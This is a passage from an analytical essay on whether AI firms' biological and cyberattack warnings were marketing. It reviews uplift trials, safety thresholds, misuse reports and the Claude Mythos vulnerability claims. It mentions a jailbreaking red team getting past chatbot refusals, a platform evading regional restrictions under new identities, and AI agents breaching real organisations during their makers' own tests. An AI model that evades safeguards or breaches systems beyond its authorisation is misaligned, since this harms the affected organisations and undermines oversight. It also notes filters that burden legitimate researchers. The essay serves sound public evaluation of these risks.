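Gryphon's more telling result concerned change over time. The team put more than a dozen questions 10,000 times to versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier, and those versions did significantly worse. Casagrande thought that a study done a year sooner would probably have found little risk, and that a year later models able to help an attacker might already be on the market. This supports Amodei's extrapolation better than the rule of thumb about computing that he gave the senators, since it at least concerns biology. But it is a trend in answers, and it leaves open what anyone could do with them. Casagrande was "surprised and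 dismayed" by how much the models knew, yet he also told the senators that no sufficiently large comparison had shown how much they would help an attacker. Anthropic had hired his firm, so he had an interest in the subject. (A sceptic could add that larger comparisons are what a firm like Gryphon sells.)

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, of George Mason University, doubted that a lack of information was what held attackers back. She had interviewed scientists from the former American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, and she told Matsakis that each step had needed different, highly trained people, including specialists in the exact pathogen. Much of their knowledge was tacit, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. Such knowledge matters especially in biology because the raw material is fragile. She allowed that AI might one day replace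 some of the specialists' work, but not their hands-on skill.

If she is right, even perfect instructions would not help a novice much. But her evidence comes from twentieth-century state programmes, and a small group today can buy standardised kits for jobs that once required a specialist. Amodei had also claimed that models would supply knowledge missing from textbooks. A beginner who can describe a failed experiment to a model and get a diagnosis has some of the help an experienced colleague would provide, though in 2023 nobody knew how much.

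### A blogger checks the footnotes

An anonymous blogger, 1a3orn, tested the published case that autumn by following every citation about biological risk in one policy paper. The paper, from a think tank called the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release for anyone to download. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), 1a3orn proposed that such an argument must show both that the model offers information people cannot easily get elsewhere and that lacking this information is a large part of what stops them from making a bioweapon. If some other obstacle accounts for 99.9% of the difficulty, a model that supplies all the missing information removes only the remaining 0.1%.

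None of the citations met both requirements. For example, the paper said GPT-4 had re-engineered known harmful compounds, but OpenAI had described compounds that were publicly available online. Some sources were policy statements that mostly cited other policy statements. The main experiment was the MIT classroom exercise, which had no control group, so nobody could say what the students would have found without chatbots. 1a3orn thought Anthropic's findings were the best evidence, but complained that outsiders could not see the data.

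Some people also dropped a source's qualifications when they used it. The think tank wrote that testing of Claude 2 had found "significant potential for biosecurity risk", although Anthropic had said the effects were probably small so far. Jonas Sandbrink, an Oxford researcher, published an article headlined "ChatGPT could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy", but in the academic paper that 1a3orn quotes, he left open how much better chatbots were than search engines at teaching such topics.

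1a3orn examined only one paper, and checking footnotes cannot establish the intent to mislead that the word "propaganda" implies. But the narrower complaint is correct, because the long list of references lawmakers were reading rested on one uncontrolled exercise and one company's private judgement.

### Secrecy

Publishing a finding that outsiders cannot inspect encourages the charge of hype, because a company would say the same thing in public whether its results were alarming or insignificant. Anthropic declined to tell Matsakis anything beyond what was in its blog post.

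Full publication could help an attacker, however, and even a negative result might reveal where beginners get stuck. That justifies withholding the biology, but Anthropic could still have told the senators how many questions there were, what share the model got right, and how that share grew with the size of the model. Casagrande disclosed some of this five months later without revealing anything dangerous, and two controlled studies published in January 2024 reported their designs and scores in detail while withholding the sensitive material.

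### Tests on paper

In the first of these studies, RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of three researchers to play attackers and plan a biological attack in one of four invented scenarios. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. In the main comparison, four teams had only the internet, and eight had the internet and one of two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023. Four specialists in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

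Attack plans from teams with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, and plans from teams without one scored 3.52. The difference could easily be due to chance, and every plan had serious flaws. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the chatbots of the time could not usefully help plan a biological attack.

With only twelve teams, the study could have missed a real effect. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect anywhere between a loss of more than a point and a gain of about 0.8. One of the chatbots also refused many detailed questions, which sent its users back to Google, so RAND was partly testing the companies' safeguards. Amodei's forecast concerned models without them. When the researchers noticed this trouble, they added a team skilled at jailbreaking. It produced the best plan of all, but the researchers credited this mainly to its careful reading of the scientific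 literature. Two other extra teams, which knew little about biology or chatbots, came last and third from last despite having a chatbot, so who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI.

The study also shows the danger of relying on early reports. Casagrande, whose firm had worked on it, told the senators in December that teams with a chatbot had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better than internet-only teams. The final report emphasised that the overall viability of the plans did not differ significantly. Teams using one of the chatbots did match or beat the internet-only teams on operations in all four scenarios, but teams using the other did not.

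OpenAI ran the second study, also with Gryphon's help, and published it as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone answered five research questions, one for each stage of making a biological threat. Graders marked the answers out of 10 without knowing which had involved AI.

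GPT-4 raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, so both could plausibly have come from chance. Access to GPT-4 did not save time either. OpenAI's red teamers had said in 2023 that the model cut their research by hours, but the tasks in the trial took only 20 to 30 minutes each, too short to test that claim.

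The experts appear to have gained more than the students, the reverse of what the warnings predicted. But OpenAI had given only the experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, so the comparison is unfair. In two of the five stages, students with GPT-4 did as well as experts without it.

Critics also thought OpenAI was wrong to apply a statistical correction to its results. Someone who tests many outcomes will find a few striking differences by luck, so researchers often apply a correction that requires stronger evidence for each one. According to Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, OpenAI's results would have counted as significant without it. So a company that critics had accused of inflating its product's powers chose the method that made those powers look smaller. This counts against the simplest version of the hype charge, although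 one could reply that in January 2024 OpenAI had a product to sell and good reason to call it safe.

Walsh thought both studies had limits that their readers were likely to forget. RAND, for instance, announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack, though its researchers had only compared written plans.

### The critique of December 2024

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed this work and reached sceptical conclusions. Its co-authors included Sayash Kapoor, who had also co-written the AI Snake Oil post against the pause letter. They found four studies of whether language models help people plan attacks. The MIT exercise did not compare the models with the internet. RAND and OpenAI had found no significant help. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without giving the number of participants or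 enough detail to tell whether chance could explain the result. Gryphon had taken part in three of the four studies, so the field depended heavily on one contractor.

They argued mainly that information is an early step in a long process. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to release the agent, and no study had linked a better written plan to success at any later stage. They recommended studying the whole process before writing policy around one part of it.

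This was a fair criticism of the warnings. But Peppin and colleagues went further and concluded that current models do not meaningfully increase the risk. Small studies that find no significant effect cannot show this. They also took reassurance from estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access needed, but Amodei feared that AI would increase that number. Several of the co-authors worked for Cohere and Mistral, which build language models and would have to obey any rules about them, so their conclusions warrant the same skepticism as Anthropic's.

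By then newer models were already overtaking the ones they were writing about. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, from March 2025, described a small study in which its newest model gave novices some help with weapons-related tasks, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Six months later Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported larger gains. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. Anthropic showed the results in charts and did not give the number of participants in the text, so outsiders again have to trust much of what it reported. Still, the planning results had moved in the direction Amodei predicted.

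### A trial in a real laboratory

Testing whether better plans lead to better laboratory work requires putting novices in a laboratory. Anthropic tried this in 2024 with eight people and found no benefit from Claude. Everyone, including those without AI, did surprisingly well at the basic tasks, which made the company suspect that tacit knowledge was less of a barrier than many people thought.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger trial, run over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked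 alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 sessions of four hours. They had five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and they practised on a laboratory virus not known to cause disease. Nobody told them which methods or materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures and did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times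 as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

Anyone who claimed that the best chatbots of mid-2025 could enable an ordinary novice to make a virus within a couple of months was wrong. Given those chatbots without filters and a stocked laboratory, 73 of 77 beginners failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks.

Experts had expected a bigger effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, and a separate panel of specialists and practised forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of figures implied that AI would more than double the success rate. Experts thus overestimated the help novices would get by a wide margin, and this comparison is the closest anyone has come to measuring that error.

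The trial cannot show that AI made no difference. So few people finished in either group that the researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. A new trial would need about 400 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% success rate. The null result means only that AI had no large effect on beginners, and a smaller effect might still matter when the possible damage is so great.

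The trial also provides little evidence about people it did not test, such as trained biologists and novices who are especially good at using AI. Participants had easier work than an attacker would, because they had a stocked laboratory and never had to join the steps into one project. But they could not study at home or ask another person for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

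The reasons for failure matter for predicting what later models will do. In the cloning task, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, the chatbots often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A better model can supply the accurate information that was missing, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology already make fewer such errors. Growing cells was supposed to depend on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Beginners can evidently learn some of the skill that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had in mind by watching others, so the barrier she described may be lower than she thought, with or without AI.

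The trial's funding counts against the charge of hype. Its sponsors were Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had written in September 2025 that it was co-sponsoring a laboratory study with Sentinel Bio through the forum, almost certainly this one. Companies that wanted only to frighten lawmakers would have had little reason to pay for a test that could embarrass them, as the researchers' published result did.

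### The companies' own thresholds

By the time that trial started, the leading labs had begun to act as if the danger might have arrived. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter tier of its own safeguards. For users, this mainly meant automatic filters that scan conversations and block a narrow class of information about weapons. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some of its coming models to reach the high-risk category in its own safety policy. In July, OpenAI gave its new ChatGPT agent the "High" rating for biology.

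Both companies called these steps precautions. Anthropic said it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education make such weapons. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that its agent could help a novice do severe harm. It had argued in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological incident before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

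Once a model beats experts on written tests of biological knowledge, those tests no longer reassure the company that built it. The company then has to assume the worst or run slow, expensive trials with people. Without those trials, it can be unable to rule out a danger that doesn't exist. The ratings therefore show that the developers had run out of inexpensive ways to prove their models safe, but are weak evidence that novices could make weapons.

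Hong's laboratory trial offers a partial check on Anthropic's decision, because its participants could use Opus 4 with the filters off. In Anthropic's planning trials, that model had produced much better plans, but in the laboratory the group with access to it finished the core tasks no more often than the group without AI. The tasks were different, and the laboratory trial could have missed a moderate effect. With hindsight the ASL-3 decision looks early but not unreasonable, since nobody had the laboratory results in May 2025 and unnecessary filters do far less harm than a pandemic.

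*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's newer models restrict a wide range of biological questions that could serve either medicine or weapons. These restrictions mostly burden researchers with legitimate questions. A company that turns away paying scientists probably believes some of what it says about the risk, though it can still be mistaken.

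### The misuse cases of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers activity it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes five biological cases. In one, someone wanted help with a grant application for research on making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. Anthropic's filter blocked the request, and the company later linked the project to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians. In another, a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic judged that Claude had given the scientist only limited help, partly because filters had blocked access to the stronger models.

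These cases differ from what the warnings of 2023 led people to expect. At least three of the five involved trained scientists or research laboratories, and the same work could lead to vaccines. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* repeats a remark by Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, that nobody was announcing a wish to kill everyone "in a comic book kind of way". It also mentions a cruder case from Google, in which a person asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making biological weapons. That request is evidence of what the person wanted, but not of what they could have done with an answer.

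Secrecy is again a problem, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and techniques. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the company's claims "cannot be verified". This is true, and Anthropic had more reason than in 2023 to care about its public image, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. Yet the report is a poor advertisement for the company. The blocked grant request had involved an intermediary platform that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and by the company's own account the platform's operator later restored access under new identities.

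Anthropic's comparison of its 2025 and current models matters most for Amodei's forecast. The company wrote that its 2025 models had been "well below the threshold" for giving a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer offer that assurance for its current models. The worry had spread from beginners copying known weapons to trained people attempting something new, and no public trial had tested the trained group. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum warned in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* that combining AI agents with specialised biological software may create abilities that do not appear when evaluators test either one alone.

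### Grading the forecast

In July 2023, Amodei warned of a "substantial risk" that models would supply all the missing pieces within two to three years, a period that ended between July 2025 and July 2026. He never put a number on "substantial". If he meant a one-in-five chance, the forecast could have been sound even if it didn't come true, so the evidence can only make it look more or less sensible.

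Casagrande was right that the models would come to know much more. The Virology Capabilities Test, designed by the nonprofit SecureBio, covers problems that arise in laboratory work and compares models with specialists answering questions in their own fields. Within a year Claude went from scoring below those specialists to comfortably above them. Whittaker had dismissed GPT-4 as "just more data and parameters", but improvement of that kind carried the models a long way. Casagrande did overestimate the pace. He suggested in December 2023 that the following year's models would make few enough errors to support a complex scientific plan, but in March 2025 Anthropic was still finding fatal mistakes in the best plans, and that summer the chatbots were giving Hong's participants wrong DNA sequences.

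No biological attack is publicly known to have depended on AI. This is weak evidence for or against the warnings, since the leading labs had installed safeguards and such attacks are rare. Mouton and colleagues found 36 biological attacks in a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, or about 0.02%, and the median number of deaths was zero. At that rate, one would expect about two attacks in three years. If AI had doubled the rate, there would have been about four, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

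The forecast's central claim, about novices, was too strong for the start of his window, on present evidence. In the summer of 2025 models helped beginners write better plans, but nearly everyone who went into the laboratory still could not fill in the missing pieces. It is unknown whether the claim was true by July 2026. The models had improved a great deal by then, and some of the errors that held Hong's participants back were ones that better models tend to correct, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models. Three years after the testimony, the forecast's supporters can point to a clear trend, and its critics can point to the only large laboratory trial, which used models that are now more than a year old.

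## Were the cyberattack warnings a sales pitch?

The best-known cyberattack warning was largely accurate, but it could still have helped sell the product it described. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at breaking into software that it would not offer the model to the public. Critics called this marketing. Outside testers later confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about the model's skill at carrying out attacks, but its claims about the flaws it had found in other people's software were less well supported.

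Claims about AI cyberattacks are easier to check than claims about bioweapons, because testers can have a model attack a network built for the test and measure how far it gets without endangering anyone. The commercial motive is also easier to see. Instructions for growing a pathogen have few lawful buyers, but banks pay well for help finding flaws in their software, and a model that can find those flaws for a thief can find them for the bank first.

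### How danger could sell

The simplest way a warning can advertise a product is by implying that anything so dangerous must be powerful. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, jokes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a technology able to wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf".

Limiting a model to a few dozen organisations may make others want it more. Refusing to sell it more widely also makes the claim that it is powerful more believable, since a company that was bluffing would normally sell it.

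Candour can also build trust. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, wrote in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (The Straits Times) that studies since the 1940s have found arguments more persuasive when the speaker admits their weaknesses, especially if the audience is educated or sceptical. She thinks Altman learned this early. In his twenties he told a Wall Street Journal reporter all about the privacy risks of his first start-up's main product.

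Cyberattack warnings can lead to sales more directly, because frightened customers can buy protection from the company that issued the warning. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word, and British government testers found that Mythos got further into a network the more tokens it used. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, reports the writer Drew Breunig's conclusion from this result that defenders will have to use more tokens looking for flaws than attackers use exploiting them. If Breunig is right, a warning about AI cyberattacks is most effective as a sales pitch when it is true.

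Showing that a company did any of this takes more than showing that it could have. The best evidence would be internal documents in which executives planned a warning as publicity, or statements from customers and investors that a warning had persuaded them. The critics discussed here have produced neither. Weaker evidence could come from the company's behaviour, such as making claims that outsiders can't reproduce, lifting a restriction after the publicity has passed but while the danger remains, or making a show of giving up something it could not have sold anyway.

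### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, in February 2019 but declined to release the full version. It feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam and phishing. It released progressively larger versions over the following months and the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Olson writes that "nothing happened beyond stirring greater intrigue" about what OpenAI was building. Sceptics still bring up the episode when a company calls a model too dangerous to release.

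The GPT-2 episode is weaker evidence of a sales tactic than its fame suggests. In February 2019 OpenAI was still a nonprofit with no product to sell, and GPT-2 was a research model that it eventually released for free. The attention may have helped with investors, since OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March and Microsoft invested a billion dollars in July, but that is a guess about Microsoft's reasons. OpenAI released a small version, watched for trouble and then released a bigger one, which is consistent with either caution or a sales tactic. OpenAI does seem to have overestimated the danger of GPT-2.

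Amodei helped build GPT-2, and seven years later he ran the company that withheld Mythos. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes him during his years at OpenAI as "anxious to the point of paranoia" about releasing its work. Listeners should still discount a habitual worrier's warnings, because he raises false alarms even without a commercial motive.

### The case against Mythos

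Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the programme for sharing the model with defenders. The company said AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times.

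The model would go to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. Anthropic listed these prices on the same page as its warning of "severe" consequences for economies and public safety.

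The warning became stronger when others repeated it. Thomas Friedman wrote in the New York Times that if Mythos became widely available, every criminal and terrorist organisation would be able to hack any major infrastructure system. Anthropic had said that such models could make attacks more frequent and destructive, which is also alarming but much vaguer.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised the most useful objection, which was that Anthropic had given no false-positive rate (here, the share of reported flaws that aren't real). Without that rate, readers can learn very little from a count of thousands of flaws, because a program that flagged every line of code would also find every flaw.

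Bender repeated the general charge she had made in 2023. *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), from the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, reports that she told the BBC the alarm was part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and a distraction from environmental destruction and exploited labour. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, who once worked at Google, had made a related complaint in her book *The AI Mirror*. According to Prospect, she thinks the industry invites people to see themselves as faulty machines and then to look for a better one. Announcing that a model outperforms nearly every human expert at a skilled job encourages people to do this, whether or not the claim is correct.

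The day after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, published his technical objections in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He argued that Anthropic had turned off sandboxing, a standard protection, when it tested the model, which made the model's job much easier than a real attacker's. He also argued that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote, though he also thought the demonstration proved that regulation and technical defences needed attention.

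Anthropic's competitors made the charge too. Altman called its approach "fear-based marketing". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told her staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. Dresser's job was to win customers from Anthropic, so her view of its pitch deserves as much skepticism as the pitch itself. Altman's objection was also odd, because in 2015 he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

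### What the testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had been measuring the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. It published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* within about a week of the announcement. The institute's most demanding tests use "cyber ranges", simulated networks with weaknesses for an attacker to find. One range imitates a company's network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

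Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic. Mythos also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level exercises in breaking into a single system, which no model could do before April 2025. It failed on a second range, designed to imitate industrial equipment, where it got stuck in the ordinary office systems it had to get through first.

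In May the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, the difference between the models on that attack could easily be luck, so the tests don't rank them reliably. Luck is a much less likely explanation for two companies' models finishing, within weeks of each other, an attack that no earlier model had finished.

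Marcus's claim that Mythos was merely incremental looks weaker after these results. The average gain was only six steps, but an intruder who gets stuck at step 16 doesn't control the network. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a similar view in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It used about fifteen tests, most of them measuring how well models build exploits, which turn a known flaw into an actual break-in. It combined the scores into one index and put Mythos about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

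Epoch AI also explained why sceptics had seen so little difference between the two. Some early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos, which really was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger one. Others used tests on which the best models were already near the maximum score. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and a critic of the coverage, had leaned on a test of that sort. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, compared Mythos's 83.1% on a test called CyberGym with Opus 4.6's 66.6% and saw "solid incremental progress". Epoch AI thought that faulty questions kept even a perfect model from scoring much above 95%, and suspected that the test could no longer separate the leaders. (It also used a later, higher score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which helps Newport's case.)

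Marcus was right, however, that the demonstrations were easier than real life. The British institute gave Mythos access to the network at the start. No staff were watching for intruders, the usual defensive software was missing, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against good defences. Friedman's warning about a terrorist who can hack any infrastructure goes far beyond these findings.

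The evidence soon extended beyond simulations. During 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, breached several real organisations, and OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that their own models had done so. After that it was hard to maintain that the danger was only marketing, and such breaches are awkward to advertise to corporate customers. But the agents were taking part in the companies' own tests, with no criminal directing them, so the breaches are closer to loss of control than to the misuse Anthropic had warned about in April.

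### Counting the false alarms

An attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it, and the evidence that Mythos was much better at finding flaws is weaker. AISLE, a security start-up, tested whether eight existing cheap models could spot a flaw that Anthropic had publicised in the operating system FreeBSD, and all eight did. Newport thought this seriously undermined Anthropic's claim, but a reader commenting on his essay cited a caveat from AISLE's own write-up. The testers had made the task easier by giving the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with a hint, whereas a real search starts with an entire program.

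Software makers did report many more flaws. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April, and 262% more in May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. But Anthropic was paying for an enormous amount of searching that spring, and nobody knows how much older models would have found on the same budget. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models. Epoch AI concluded more cautiously that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's main advantages were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws mattered.

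A progress report that Anthropic published on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave the figure Khlaaf had asked for. Mythos had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Human reviewers, mostly at six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and judged 90.6% to be real flaws and 62.4% to be of high or critical severity. So roughly one in ten was a false alarm, and nearly four in ten were either false or less serious than Mythos had rated them.

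Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings nearly five months into the project. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that only 2,736 of 26,153 claimed findings had reached the ledger. Software maintainers had fixed 202 of them, and the ledger listed 245 as withdrawn. Garrity thought this cast doubt on Anthropic's latest claim that 91.4% of its checked findings were real.

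The withdrawn findings make up 9% of the ledger, which agrees almost exactly with Anthropic's figure, but more than half of the settled cases. The second percentage is likely to fall, because bad reports probably get settled sooner: a maintainer can reject one in an afternoon but may need weeks to write and release a repair. Garrity's other findings are harder to explain away. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Anthropic's dashboard also counted 421 repaired flaws, while its ledger listed 202.

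The curl project, which makes a free program for transferring data that runs on a vast number of devices, best illustrates the problem. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received the results of a Mythos scan in May. The scan reported five vulnerabilities, and his team confirmed one, of low severity. In a post excerpted on bubbles.town, he concluded that the hype around Mythos "so far was primarily marketing". Several other AI tools had already searched curl, so this was an unusually hard test. But in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced 22 fixes for a single release in October. Unless programmers had introduced most of those flaws over the summer, the Mythos scan had missed them.

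That autumn curl also joined a free scanning service run by Anthropic, which does not appear to disclose which model it uses. The first report, in November, listed 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, writes that his team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were bugs that didn't affect security, three weren't bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the weakness it warned about. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities, although he noted that curl had recently tightened its own definition.

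Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) were right if a report only has to identify something that needed fixing, but only 5 (11%) were right if it has to identify a security flaw. A company that advertises the higher figure and a maintainer who complains about the lower one can both be telling the truth. Khlaaf's objection is now mostly a dispute about definitions, which Anthropic could help settle by publishing how its checkers decide that a finding is real. Schneier's complaint that the company "just says 'trust us'" was fair in June and is still partly fair, since about nine in ten of the claimed findings were still not in the ledger when Garrity looked. One good reason to delay is that publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers.

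### What the restriction cost Anthropic

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model within nine months. Anthropic has loosened its restrictions more slowly. It released a slightly stronger successor, Mythos 5, in June, and on 6 October it opened three levels of access for security professionals who apply and qualify. A company that wanted only short-term publicity could have dropped the restrictions by then. However, the professionals who qualify for access are also promising customers.

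Withholding its best model from the public should have cost Anthropic sales, which would be evidence of sincerity. But Dresser, who was hardly a neutral source, also said in the memo that Anthropic had failed to buy enough computing power. If that is true, Anthropic might have struggled to serve Mythos to everyone anyway, and it sacrificed less than it appeared to.

Nor is there good evidence that the warning brought in money. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $30 billion, ahead of the $25 billion OpenAI last reported, but Platformer was already giving that figure within a week of the announcement, too soon for Mythos to explain it. (Dresser claimed that accounting choices inflated it by $8 billion.)

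Fear can also hurt the companies. Platformer cites a survey in which most voters thought AI was advancing too quickly, and in April, after a man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and reports themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, so the companies evidently prefer a cheerful message when they advertise to ordinary households. If fear sells AI, it more likely works on investors and corporate security departments, who can see a dangerous model as a valuable one. That would fit the timing, since Olson noted in April that Anthropic was preparing to go public.

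### The charge returns

The argument resumed in September 2026, after researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

Critics answered within days. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), revived Vinsel's word "criti-hype". He argued that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that the extinction story depends on mistaking a figure of speech about its "goals" for a real cause of its behaviour. Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, wrote *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026). Marx says in the full headline that the industry spreads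 the idea "So It Can Fill Its Pockets", and adds that stories of rogue agents attract press coverage and impress investors. Serazio's article followed on 9 October.

These writers differ about motive, much as the critics of 2023 did. Marx, in a headline, alleges a purpose behind the warnings. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Serazio thinks the warnings are part of the sale "intentional or not", and that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising". His position is more defensible than Marx's, but it is also hard to test. If a warning sells AI whether or not anyone means it to, and whether or not it is true, then selling AI is a side effect that almost any statement about a powerful product would have.

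The targets had not changed much since 2023 either. Seymour mentions bioweapons laboratories only as something a rogue AI might seize. Prospect's essay, otherwise scathing about the industry, accepts that "in the hands of malign actors" AI could disrupt essential parts of the internet and even help build bioweapons, though it adds that the latter could be hard in practice.

### Alexander's reply

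Alexander answered the critics on Astral Codex Ten, calling three versions of the charge "clearly false": that the warnings advertise the product, that they distract from present harms, and that they help a few large companies get favourable rules.

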